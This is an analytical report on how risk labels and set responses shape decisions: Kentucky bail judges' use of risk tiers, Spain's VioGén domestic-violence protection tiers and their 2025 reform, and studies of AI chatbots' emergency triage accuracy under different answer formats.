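The low/moderate line can be used to estimate how often judges were already using the label before the law. Being just below that line made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If the label has the same effect on every judge who hears it, judges were already using it in about 80 percent of cases (7.9/9.9), and the law introduced it in the other 20 percent.

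Those newly informed judges could have added at most 1.6 points at the moderate/high line. If the entire 6.5-point gap before the law came from the label, which judges used in only 80 percent of cases, the label's full effect would be 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points, and a fifth of that is 1.6. That leaves at least 4.6 of the 6.2 points for the recommendation. An increase of 4.6 to 6.2 points is roughly 30 to 40 percent of the 16 percent baseline.

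That range is less certain than it looks because it treats each estimate in the table as exact, although the figures from before the law rest on less than three months of cases. Kentucky had changed its point system that March, so earlier scores were not comparable. The first design gives some independent support. Among people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk factors, the "low risk" label gave the judge no new information, yet the share who avoided money bail rose about 15 percentage points from 66 percent.

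The low/moderate line also gives the most direct evidence about the effect of the labels. After the law took effect, defendants on both sides of the line had the same recommendation, but those just below it were 9.9 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. The label probably accounts for much of this gap, but perhaps not all of it. A pending case adds 7 points to the risk score, so defendants with pending cases first appear just above the line. Judges also hear about those cases and may be responding to them as well as to the label.

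Other studies have found similar effects. Albright cites a 2018 study by Bo Cowgill, who found that crossing from one risk label to the next affected what happened to defendants assessed with COMPAS, another American risk tool. Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guideline calculations. When a mistake made the recommended sentence too high or too low, the actual sentence tended to move in the same direction.

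### Whether a recommendation protects the judge

Judges already knew the risk labels in most Kentucky cases, so a recommendation based on those labels gave them little new information. Albright suggests it changed their incentives instead. If a judge follows the legislature's recommendation and the defendant then commits a crime, some of the blame falls on the legislature.

In Albright's model, a judge compares two costs. Money bail may keep the defendant in jail, while release without it may lead to a missed court date or a new arrest. The judge sets money bail when

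*p* × (blame for a bad release) > *q* × (cost of detaining someone),

where *p* is the chance of misconduct after release and *q* is the chance that the defendant can't pay. Suppose the judge counts the cost of detention as 1 and the blame as 4, and half of defendants can't pay. The judge then sets money bail whenever *p* is above 12.5 percent. If the recommendation halves the blame, the threshold doubles to 25 percent. The same judge becomes more lenient without learning anything about the defendant.

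Albright tested this theory against only one alternative, that recommendations do nothing except convey predictions. The results are strong evidence against that alternative, but they fit other explanations equally well. Judges may have felt bound to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to agree than to give the officer a reason for disagreeing.

Research on elections gives the blame theory some support. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon after, and misconduct rates changed little. Judges who expect more scrutiny may well want a recommendation to back their decisions, but judges who simply wanted to look tough before an election would have behaved the same way.

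### Why few more people left jail

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) find that the same law had a much weaker effect. The release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 to 67 percent, then fell below its pre-reform level within a couple of years. If judges had followed every recommendation, the rate would have risen by 37 points. The median judge allowed release without money bail for only 37 percent of these defendants, and so overruled the recommendation in about two-thirds of cases. Some judges allowed it for more than 70 percent of them, while others almost never did.

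The two findings are compatible, mainly because the studies measure different outcomes. Albright counts first decisions that require no money. Stevenson and Doleac count people who got out, including those who paid. McKay describes the case of Keith White, who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he could not pay the $7,500 bail that a Kentucky judge set in 2018. Many other defendants pay, or a judge lowers the amount after the first day.

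Before the law, 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants avoided money bail, but 63 percent got out of jail. If everyone without money bail got out, so did 32 of the other 69 in every hundred, or 46 percent. At that rate, if 15 more defendants in every hundred avoided money bail, about 7 of them would have gotten out anyway, so the release rate would rise by only about 8 points.

That is still twice the increase Stevenson and Doleac found. Perhaps judges mostly dropped money bail where the amount had been small enough for defendants to pay. The switch from arrests to citations may also have kept some of the easiest releases out of the later figures, which come from a simple comparison of release rates before and after the law. The evidence on money bail alone agrees fairly well. The Intercept (2020) put the early rise in releases without bail at 13 percentage points, close to Albright's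 15.

The percentages also make the effects seem further apart than they are. Before the law, 18 percent of defendants with a risk score of 13 avoided money bail. The estimate from Albright's first design is that the law raised that share by about 10 percentage points. That is an increase of more than half, but roughly seven in ten of these defendants still had to post money.

Missed court dates and pretrial crime both increased with the extra releases, according to Megan Stevenson's study of more than a million cases, summarized in the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017).

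Kentucky later tried a rule that judges could not override. Between 2013 and 2017 it phased in automatic release for people with low risk scores who faced certain nonviolent misdemeanor charges. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, finds that the share released with no financial conditions rose by 50 percentage points and that total hours in detention fell by about 43 percent. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 points and new arrests by 0.7 points, though the increase in arrests was too small to distinguish from chance. These defendants posed less risk than most of those covered by the 2011 law, so the comparison is imperfect, but a cut point has far more effect on jail time when it triggers release automatically than when a judge decides.

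### Whether judges override wisely

A judge who departs from a recommendation may have information the tool lacks. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city. Release rates there fall sharply at the score where the recommendation changes from release to detention.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, the algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If more of the judge's 80 miss court or get arrested than the algorithm's 80, the judge has made the decisions less accurate. This comparison doesn't penalize judges for being stricter or more lenient than the tool.

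Some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would have released were actually in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could trace how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges. They then extended that pattern to a hypothetical judge who released everyone below a given score.

Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen at random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. The 10 percent of judges who beat the algorithm were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker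 judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing about a serious violent arrest in someone else's case.

This is strong evidence against assuming that an override reflects better information. It doesn't show that the city put its cut point in the right place, because the researchers adjusted the algorithm's cut point to match each judge's release rate. The benchmark also ranks people by score. A tool that gave judges only three broad tiers would rank people less finely, so judges might outperform it more easily.

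### When decisions change but outcomes do not

The randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoids much of this statistical reconstruction. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court commissioners saw the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation in a random half of first hearings. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results after two years of follow-up.

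The assessment moved judges' decisions modestly toward its recommendations. The figures below are for defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrests.

| Decision | Assessment shown | Assessment not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signed promise | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

The changes in decisions did not improve any outcomes. New crimes occurred in 28 percent of cases with the assessment and 27 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Violent crimes, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

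The researchers offer two tentative explanations. First, people in Dane County with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. Second, cash bail seemed to change the behavior of only about 5 percent of defendants. Money may matter somewhat more in Kentucky. Albright estimates that among people spared money bail there by automatic release, 12 percent of those who would otherwise have come to court failed to appear.

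The average number of days in jail did not change, but this does not show that the same people went to jail. Defendants with high scores got cash bail more often and those with low scores got it less often, so extra days in jail for one group could have cancelled out days saved for the other. Some defendants may therefore have stayed in jail because of their scores. Many defendants may also have been able to pay small amounts of bail, so getting cash bail would not have kept them in jail.

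Judges' decisions also changed little overall in Virginia, where the tool was used in sentencing. In 2002 the state adopted a tool to identify the lowest-risk 25 percent of people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses, so that judges could divert them from prison or jail. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the diversion rate among those eligible for assessment went from 34 to 33 percent. The median judge diverted only about 40 percent of the people the tool recommended for diversion. These statewide averages don't show whether judges treated people just inside the 25 percent line differently from people just outside it. As in Dane County, the tool could have changed which people got the lighter sentence without changing the total number.

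### New York's release recommendations

Judges in New York City depart from recommendations even more clearly. In the arraignments that the Data Collaborative for Justice studied, the city's tool recommended release without conditions in 79 percent of violent felony cases, while judges ordered it in 25 percent.

Those two figures cover all violent felony cases, so they don't measure how often judges agreed with the tool. In violent felony cases where the tool recommended release without conditions, judges ordered it 30 percent of the time, supervised release 29 percent, and bail or detention 41 percent. When the tool recommended against unconditional release, judges agreed 96 percent of the time. Immigration officers in Hausman's study also followed recommendations against release more often than recommendations for it.

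Judges also distinguished between people with the same recommendation. The city's scores run from 0 to 25, and a higher score means a person is more likely to come to court. In violent felony cases with a release recommendation, judges released without conditions 39 percent of people with a score of 25, but only 17 percent of those with scores from 19 to 22. They may have looked at the score itself or at the facts that produced it.

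The tool predicts only whether people will return to court. Under New York law, judges are supposed to decide bail on the same basis and may not set it because they think someone is dangerous. Yet judges followed only 11 percent of release recommendations in cases involving violent felony weapons charges. Earlier research found that people facing felony weapons charges were more likely than others to return to court, after controlling for other factors, so many judges were probably considering danger. However, the law also requires judges to consider any history of using or possessing firearms, which complicates this interpretation.

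Kentucky's judges overruled most of the recommendations they received but still became more lenient because of them, so low agreement doesn't prove that recommendations have no influence. The New York study has no comparable group of cases decided without the tool, and it can't show whether judges looked at the tool's results. It recommends more training for judges on the tool, which might help if they misunderstand it, but probably not if they understand it and fear bad publicity.

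How often judges follow recommendations also varies by court. In nonviolent felony cases, Bronx judges followed 72 percent of release recommendations, while judges in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island followed between 39 and 43 percent. Garrett and Monahan note in *Judging Risk* that a federal judge found judges in Harris County, Texas, rejecting release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time.

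### Whether departures differ by race

Among people charged with violent felonies, New York's tool recommended release without conditions at nearly the same rate for each racial group, but judges followed that recommendation more often for some groups than for others.

| Violent felony cases with a release recommendation | Released without conditions | Bail set |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 26% | 44% |
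| Hispanic defendants | 32% | 39% |
| White defendants | 43% | 29% |

The gap between the rates at which Black and white defendants are released without conditions shrinks from 17 percentage points to 9 after the Data Collaborative for Justice accounts for charges, criminal history, housing and other factors. The organization attributes the gap to judges counting criminal history and unstable housing twice, since the tool's score already includes them. That probably explains part of the gap. The remaining 9 points could reflect bias, but they could also reflect differences in the accusations, because the data group some very different charges together, such as robbery and homicide.

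Judges who followed a tool more closely would not necessarily treat people equally. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* applied a machine-learning model, different from the city's tool, to New York City data. Although the model had no information about race, it recommended releasing white defendants 8 percentage points more often than Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be arrested. The finding shows why equal recommendation rates are a weak test of fairness. A tool can recommend release at the same rate for two groups and still treat equally risky members of each group differently.

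Sources disagree about whether Kentucky's tool increased racial disparities. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute says it increased them in pretrial release, while Stevenson found no effect on disparities in detention after accounting for differing regional trends. Both could be true if release rates rose faster in parts of the state with fewer Black defendants. The statewide gap would then widen even if each judge treated Black and white defendants no differently from before. In Pittsburgh, disparities were smaller among judges who followed the tool more often. The evidence does not support a general rule that either following the tool or overriding it makes bail fairer.

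### A trial that could settle the question

None of these studies randomly varies the label alone. Dane County's trial compared providing both scores and recommendations with providing no assessment, and Kentucky's law changed two things at once. A better trial would use a court where judges see a label but not the points. For defendants within one point of the cutoff between "moderate" and "high" risk, it would randomize which label the judge sees and, separately, whether the judge also sees a recommendation.

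If the label changed decisions without a recommendation, courts that give judges only labels would need to justify their cut points as carefully as courts that recommend actions. If only the recommendation changed decisions, a court could correct a harmful scheme by changing the response rule without changing the tiers. The trial should run for several years, because Kentucky's gains faded, and should record bail decisions, days in jail, missed court dates and new arrests by race.

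Such a study would also have to be large. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, it would need about 950 marginal cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in release without money bail from 16 to 21 percent. To have the same chance of detecting a rise in actual release from 63 to 65 percent, it would need about 9,000 in each group, which helps explain why researchers know more about bail orders than about who stays in jail.

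A serious objection to the trial is that some defendants would spend time in jail because of a random draw. A court could reduce the harm by guaranteeing everyone in the trial a prompt second hearing, where a judge would see the full score. The existing system already makes similar distinctions on weak grounds. In Kentucky, being unable to prove a means of support could move someone from 13 points to 14.

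## Do set responses protect people placed in the lower tiers?

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man reported for attacking his partner will attack her again. Her risk tier helps decide how much protection she gets, so the greater danger is a label that is too low, unlike in bail, where a label that is too high can keep a defendant in jail. The Interior Ministry sets a mandatory minimum response for each tier. In the lowest tier, that response is mostly advice and occasional contact. Women in that tier are less likely to die than women in the higher tiers, but it isn't possible to tell from the published figures whether the response itself makes them safer.

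### From 35 questions to a police response

VioGén has run since July 2007 in all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. When a woman reports an attack or a threat, an officer answers about 35 questions on matters such as the severity of the violence, the man's access to weapons and whether she has left him or plans to. The officer can draw on witnesses and police records as well as her account. A formula weights the answers to produce a score, which determines the tier. Juan José López Ossorio, a ministry psychologist who helped create the system, declined to reveal the formula to AlgorithmWatch for its article *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

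Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues, researchers in Valencia, explain that the score covers any new violence by the man, whether physical, sexual or psychological, and even a breach of a court order. It does not estimate the risk of death. Since 2019 a separate calculation has used some of the same answers to estimate the risk of very serious or lethal violence. A high result makes the case one of "special relevance" and can raise the woman's tier automatically.

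Until 2025 VioGén had five tiers. The responses shown for the top three tiers come from the current protocol, issued by the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the ministry's security department.

| Tier | Longest time to reassessment | Main police response |
|---|---|---|
| Not appreciated | 90 days | Information and safety advice, much as for anyone who reports a crime |
| Low | 60 days | Mainly follow-up calls |
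| Medium | 30 days | Occasional checks at her home, workplace and children's school |
| High | 7 days | Frequent checks on the man's movements |
| Extreme | 72 hours | Round-the-clock protection |

Officers may move a woman up a tier but not down. AlgorithmWatch reports that a 2014 study found officers kept the automatic tier 95 percent of the time. Officials gave the New York Times the same figure a decade later, in an article that The Star republished, but they may have been quoting the same study. Newer evidence is scarce. In the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, the criminologist Juan José Medina says that researchers have not systematically studied how police and courts use the tool.

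Officers' power to raise a tier is the main safeguard when the form misses something, and they seem to use it in about one case in 20. That rate could mean that the form usually captures what they know, or that they are too busy to question it.

### Lobna Hemid and Lina

On January 11, 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a wooden shoe rack in their apartment outside Madrid. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and she went home with no further protection. Her husband left custody the next day. She soon won a restraining order, but he moved into an apartment less than 500 meters away and kept threatening her. Her brother-in-law says that when he asked her public lawyer for help, the lawyer replied that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Seven weeks after the beating, before the 60-day limit for reassessing a low-risk case had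 passed, her husband stabbed her to death and killed himself.

The form may have missed important facts. Hemid was tired during the police interview and wanted to go home, and her neighbors told the Times that nobody had interviewed them.

In January 2025 a woman named Lina, from the town of Benalmádena, told police that her former partner had been threatening her. VioGén rated her risk as medium, which meant a follow-up was due within 30 days rather than the week set for high risk. A court in Málaga refused her a restraining order. About three weeks later, on February 9, she died in a fire at her home. Police arrested her former partner, who had allegedly let himself in with his key.

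Neither death shows how often VioGén is wrong. A low rating means an attack is less likely, and even a perfectly calibrated tool would give that rating to some women whose partners later kill them. Judging the tiers requires knowing how many women were in each and what happened to all of them.

### Repeat attacks and killings in each tier

According to the Interior Ministry, about 8 percent of women in the lowest tier, "not appreciated," and 14 percent of those in the low tier have reported further harm. Most people would not call a 14 percent risk low. The Observatorio Estatal de Violencia sobre la Mujer's *Mujeres víctimas de violencia en la pareja o expareja con atención policial* counts 43,595 open cases in the lowest tier and 43,895 in the low tier at the end of 2024. At the ministry's rates, about 9,600 of those cases would lead to a new report.

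The ministry also says that repeat attacks occur in about 15 percent of all cases. If that figure covers the same people and period, the rate in the top three tiers must be around 35 to 40 percent, which would mean that the tiers do separate women by risk.

Martínez Garay and colleagues list the tiers assigned to women who were killed in 2019 and 2020 after reporting a partner. The table compares their list with the Observatorio's year-end counts of open cases, added across the two years.

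| Tier | Women killed | Open cases, both years | Killings per 10,000 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not appreciated | 6 | 61,511 | 1.0 |
| Low | 3 | 50,086 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 6 | 12,570 | 4.8 |
| High | 1 | 824 | 12.1 |
| Extreme | 0 | 20 | 0 |

These rates are rough because one more death in the high tier would have doubled its rate, the list gives no tier for another four women who had reported, and the counts leave out closed cases. But the death rate in the top three tiers combined was about six times the rate in the bottom two. The risk of death seems to have differed much less between the bottom two tiers, although a difference of six deaths to three could easily be chance.

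Nine of the 16 deaths were still in the bottom two tiers, because those tiers held 89 percent of the cases. Suppose 90,000 women are in a low tier where 1 in 10,000 dies each year, and 10,000 women are in higher tiers where 5 in 10,000 die. Nine women in the low tier would die and five in the higher tiers. Nearly two-thirds of the deaths would be in the low tier, even though each woman in the higher tiers was five times as likely to die.

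The share of deaths in the low tiers is therefore a poor test of the tool, and it varies between counts. The Times found that 55 of 98 women whose cases appeared in judicial reports had been in the bottom two tiers, while Martínez Garay and colleagues' figures for 2007 to 2016 show 64 of the 81 women with a known tier. But the arithmetic doesn't justify giving women in the low tier almost no protection. A measure that prevented a fifth of killings in every tier would save more lives in the low tier than in all the others combined, though police would have to extend it to 90,000 women.

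Whether it is worthwhile to flag many cases to catch a few killings depends on the response. Martínez Garay and colleagues estimate that about 16 women a year are killed after reporting a partner, and that the lethal-violence calculation would flag some 11,000 cases, including at most 13 of these women. Jailing every flagged man would mean locking up about 846 men to prevent one killing, which they consider indefensible. They do not object to giving all 11,000 women more police protection if the police have the resources.

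### What changed in July 2025

A new protocol abolished the "not appreciated" tier on July 1, 2025, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025), although the date in the protocol itself is June 30. The security department's reason was that the name implied no risk, even though some women in the tier were later seriously attacked. The lowest tier is now "low". Police must reassess a case in this tier within 60 days if a restraining order or other criminal court measure is in force, and within 90 days if none is.

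For women who would have been in the two old tiers, the deadlines changed as follows.

| Former tier | Court measure in force | No court measure |
|---|---|---|
| Not appreciated | From 90 to 60 days | Still 90 days |
| Low | Still 60 days | From 60 to 90 days |

The reform therefore makes reassessment earlier for one group and later for another. The routine deadline is unchanged for everyone else in the two old tiers.

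Some parts of the response are more substantial. Officers must keep in contact with every low-risk woman, though the protocol sets no minimum frequency. They must also ask a man with a gun license to hand over his weapons. They must supervise certain cases for at least three months before closing them, including those rated medium or above in the previous three months. A first reassessment is due within 15 days for women at medium risk or above, and for low-risk women who obtain a court measure. If the BBC's account of the old 30-day rule is complete, the new deadline would have brought Lina's case up for review before she died. However, a review is useful only if it uncovers something new, since the same answers would produce much the same result.

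Splitting the low tier by court measures has a drawback, because judges can see the risk rating when they decide whether to grant a measure. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her bottom-tier rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband stabbed her to death about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state. Under the new rules, a woman in her position would wait longest for a reassessment, both because her rating was low and because she had no court order, which the judge had refused partly on the basis of that rating.

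### Results since the reform

The 2025 figures below come from the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from Elia's *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (2026).

| Open cases | Not appreciated | Low | Medium | High | Extreme | Medium or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 32,242 | 36,849 | 13,223 | 1,007 | 20 | 17.1% |
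| End of 2024 | 43,595 | 43,895 | 13,611 | 849 | 12 | 14.2% |
| October 31, 2025 | – | 89,006 | 14,753 | 988 | 23 | 15.0% |
| October 31, 2026 | – | 89,541 | 16,405 | 1,026 | 20 | 16.3% |

The new low tier is about as large as the two old tiers combined. The share of cases at medium risk or above has risen since the end of 2024 but remains below the 2023 level, so there is little sign that the reform moved many women into tiers with stronger protection. The ministry publishes one total for the low tier, so outsiders can't tell how many women have the 90-day deadline.

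"Medium" may now be the more misleading label. According to *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia* (Baena, 2026), 12,915 of the 16,355 medium-risk cases in August 2026 were also cases of special relevance. In these cases, about four-fifths of the total, the woman's answers indicate a markedly higher chance of very serious or lethal violence. A judge who saw only the word "medium" would not know this, but the protocol requires police to send judges and prosecutors a separate warning.

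Partners or former partners killed 47 women in Spain between January 1 and November 23, 2026. Elia reports that 13 of the women had filed a complaint and eight had a restraining order in force. In the first 11 months of 2025 the total was 42, according to the Ministerio de Igualdad's *Principales datos Noviembre 2025* (2025). It isn't possible to tell from these totals whether the reform helped or did harm, because most of the women killed in 2026 had never filed a complaint and the figures don't include the tiers of those who had.

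### The ministry and its critics

The ministry's main defense is that repeat attacks have fallen from 40 percent of cases to about 15 percent since 2007. It adds that killings are too rare to predict accurately, since only about 0.03 percent of the 814,000 women who had reported violence were later killed. Some of them were killed more than a year after their first assessment, or by a different partner, so their original tier may be weak evidence of how well the tool works.

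The point about rare events is sound. The fall in repeat attacks is weaker evidence because there is no comparison group. The recorded fall could also reflect more women coming forward with less serious complaints over the years, or women becoming less willing to report a second time. López Ossorio's team also found that VioGén's accuracy was between 0.66 and 0.80, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. That supports the ranking of women by risk, but it doesn't test whether the response to each tier protects them.

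Some victims' organizations say that no woman who goes to the police should get a low rating, because reporting a man is itself dangerous. He may take it as a sign that he is losing control of her. This is a good argument against the word "low". But if every open case were rated at least medium, police would have to spread the stronger measures over about six times as many women, and in some places one officer is already responsible for more than 100 women.

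Critics also doubt the information behind the ratings. A woman from southern Spain told the Times that she repeatedly got a low rating because fear and shame kept her from telling the police everything. After she began working with a specialist lawyer, her rating rose to extreme.

Women born abroad may have a similar problem. They are overrepresented in the lowest tiers, which the ministry attributes to their reporting fewer new attacks after the first complaint. Martínez Garay and colleagues ask whether they suffer fewer attacks or just return to the police less often. If they return less often, a tool built on repeat reports will underestimate their danger. From 2015 to 2021, about 13 of every million women born abroad were killed after reporting a partner, compared with 2.5 of every million born in Spain. That gap is worrying but not conclusive, because women born abroad also report violence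 more often, so more of them are in the system.

Morondo Taramundi (2025), in *Prevenzione versus predizione del rischio*, notes a persistent complaint that Spain does not regularly and reliably evaluate its protection system. In 2018 the ministry did not approve a free, confidential audit proposed by Eticas, an organization that studies the social effects of technology. López Ossorio told the BBC that an outside audit could endanger the women in the database. That is a reason to control access to individual files, but it doesn't rule out publishing totals.

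The most useful totals would show, for each tier, how many women had a court measure, what protection police actually gave them, and how many were attacked again within a fixed period. The ministry could then compare women just below the line between the low and medium tiers with those just above it, as Albright did with bail defendants in Kentucky. Fewer attacks just above the line would suggest that the medium-tier measures work.

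The reform allows another comparison. Women in the old low tier without a court measure now wait up to 90 days for a reassessment instead of 60, while the limit for those with a measure is still 60. If attacks rose more in the group with the longer wait, that would be evidence that earlier reassessment protects women. Police reports alone would not be enough, because a woman who hears from an officer more often also has more chances to report an attack. The ministry would also need surveys or hospital records.

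## Do the answer categories cause errors in medical triage?

Answer categories can cause triage errors, but they can also prevent them. The clearest evidence comes from chatbot tests in which researchers described the same patient and changed only the form of the answer. In one test, three models rarely or never sent an asthma patient to the emergency room when they had to pick a letter, but always did when they could answer freely. In a later test with more cases, picking a letter made models more accurate. Two large hospital studies of triage software did not separate the effect of the categories from the effect of the software.

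### Five levels and a crowded middle

When a patient arrives at an American emergency department, a nurse usually assigns one of the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index.

| Level | Who belongs in it | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patients who need a life-saving intervention at once | Immediate treatment |
| 2 | Patients at high risk, for example with severely abnormal vital signs | A doctor within minutes |
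| 3 | Stable patients who will probably need several resources, such as blood tests and a scan | The main queue |
| 4 | Patients who will probably need one resource | Often a separate fast track |
| 5 | Patients who will probably need none | Often a separate fast track |

Levels 1 and 2 of the scale reflect danger, while levels 3 to 5 reflect how much work the nurse expects the patient to require. According to ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023), these lower levels take little account of the risk of a bad outcome, and the whole scale relies heavily on the nurse's intuition.

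Patients in level 3 tend to wait longest, because the sickest go ahead of them and the least sick often go to the fast track. Level 3 is also crowded. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, reports that it held 49 percent of visits at the three emergency departments studied before they began using AI.

Suppose ten level 3 patients are waiting and a doctor sees one every 12 minutes. The label doesn't rank them, so the three sickest wait 54 minutes on average, like everyone else. If the department split the level and saw those three first, their average wait would fall to 12 minutes, and the average for the other seven would rise to 72. The total wait would stay the same, so a finer scale helps only if it identifies the patients whom waiting would harm most.

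### What ChatGPT Health got wrong

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested whether it could tell people how urgently they needed care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient passed on somebody else's opinion of the symptoms.

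The service had to choose one of four letters. In half the vignettes, three doctors had agreed on a single correct level.

| Correct answer | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 35% | – | 65% |
| B: see a doctor in the next few weeks | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: go to the emergency room now | 48% | 52% | – |

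The 52 percent figure, which attracted most of the attention, represents 33 of 64 answers about just two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). The supplement by Ramaswamy and colleagues shows that the service under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 answers and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. All five ketoacidosis errors came in the version with laboratory results, so the extra information seems to have led the service to underestimate the urgency. The service made no errors in 128 further answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta.

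Several of the wrong answers described the danger in the explanation but chose a letter that did not reflect it. One response called the patient's carbon dioxide level "an early sign you're not ventilating well" but chose C, noting that he was still speaking in full sentences. Others identified "early or mild" ketoacidosis and chose C, although even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency. A hospital or insurer that recorded only the letter would lose the warning in the explanation.

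The opinions of friends and family mattered mostly in borderline cases, where the doctors had accepted two neighboring levels. With a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", 13 percent of answers shifted to another level, compared with 3 percent without one. Some of the remarks raised a false alarm, which weakens this as evidence of false reassurance. Of all 40 shifts, with or without a remark, 21 were toward less urgent care. Almost all the answers that shifted after a remark were still within the range the doctors accepted. In the clear urgent and emergency cases, under-triage was 13 percent with a remark and 18 percent without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

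The prompt also required the service to rely only on the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, state its confidence and choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. According to the peer review file, one reviewer suggested letting it answer freely and sorting the answers afterward. The researchers kept the fixed format because it made results easier to reproduce, and listed it as a limitation. OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the service.

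### Whether the letter caused the failures

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested that objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). In an earlier version, they said that the format, "not model capability", drove the failures, but they narrowed the claim after a second study gave different results.

The first study tested five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on 17 new scenarios, which AI models wrote under a doctor's direction. Accuracy was 64 percent with the restrictions and 70 percent when the models received ordinary patient messages and could answer freely. The two conditions differed in several ways, including the background instructions to the models.

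A narrower test used the same asthma case throughout and changed only the answer format. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care. The third column shows the results under the original study's full set of restrictions.

| Model | Must pick a letter | Free text | All restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 12 of 22 |
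| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also changed the restrictions one at a time for four of the models, using the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. GPT-5.2 got 5 of 10 answers right with a forced letter, whether or not the researchers added the instruction to use only the message, the ban on questions or the word limit. When they replaced the letter with free text, it got all 10 right. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 6 to 10 with free text, and the other restrictions made less difference. The two Claude models got every answer right in all of these versions. In these two cases, the forced choice caused far more errors than any other single restriction, but only in some models.

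The result did not hold for the original study's own wording. Given that study's symptoms-only asthma prompt, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care with the restrictions in place and less urgent care without them. The wording of the case could also matter more than the format. Claude Opus 4.6 had to choose a letter every time, but it recommended emergency care for ketoacidosis in all eight versions without a remark from friends or family and in only one of the eight versions with a remark.

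### Six models and four formats

The second study used all 60 original vignettes, in the version that described a white man and included no remark or obstacle to care. It tested GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also had each vignette rewritten in words a patient might use, keeping the facts the same. A doctor on the team checked the rewrites without seeing any model's answers, and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency.

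| Wording | Answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all restrictions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text, no restrictions | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's own style | Letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

In this study, free-text answers made little difference to overall accuracy with the original wording and lowered it with the patient-style wording. The most accurate combination was a patient-style message with a forced category. Removing the restrictions also doubled under-triage in the emergency vignettes, the opposite of the result in the first study's asthma test.

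The free-text answers to the emergency vignettes help explain the difference. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient couldn't test. Two AI judges then had to assign each answer a letter based on its main recommendation, and they chose C for many of these answers. Every free-text answer that the judges counted as an under-triaged emergency was a C. When the models had to answer the same messages with a letter, they chose D for the ketoacidosis case every time.

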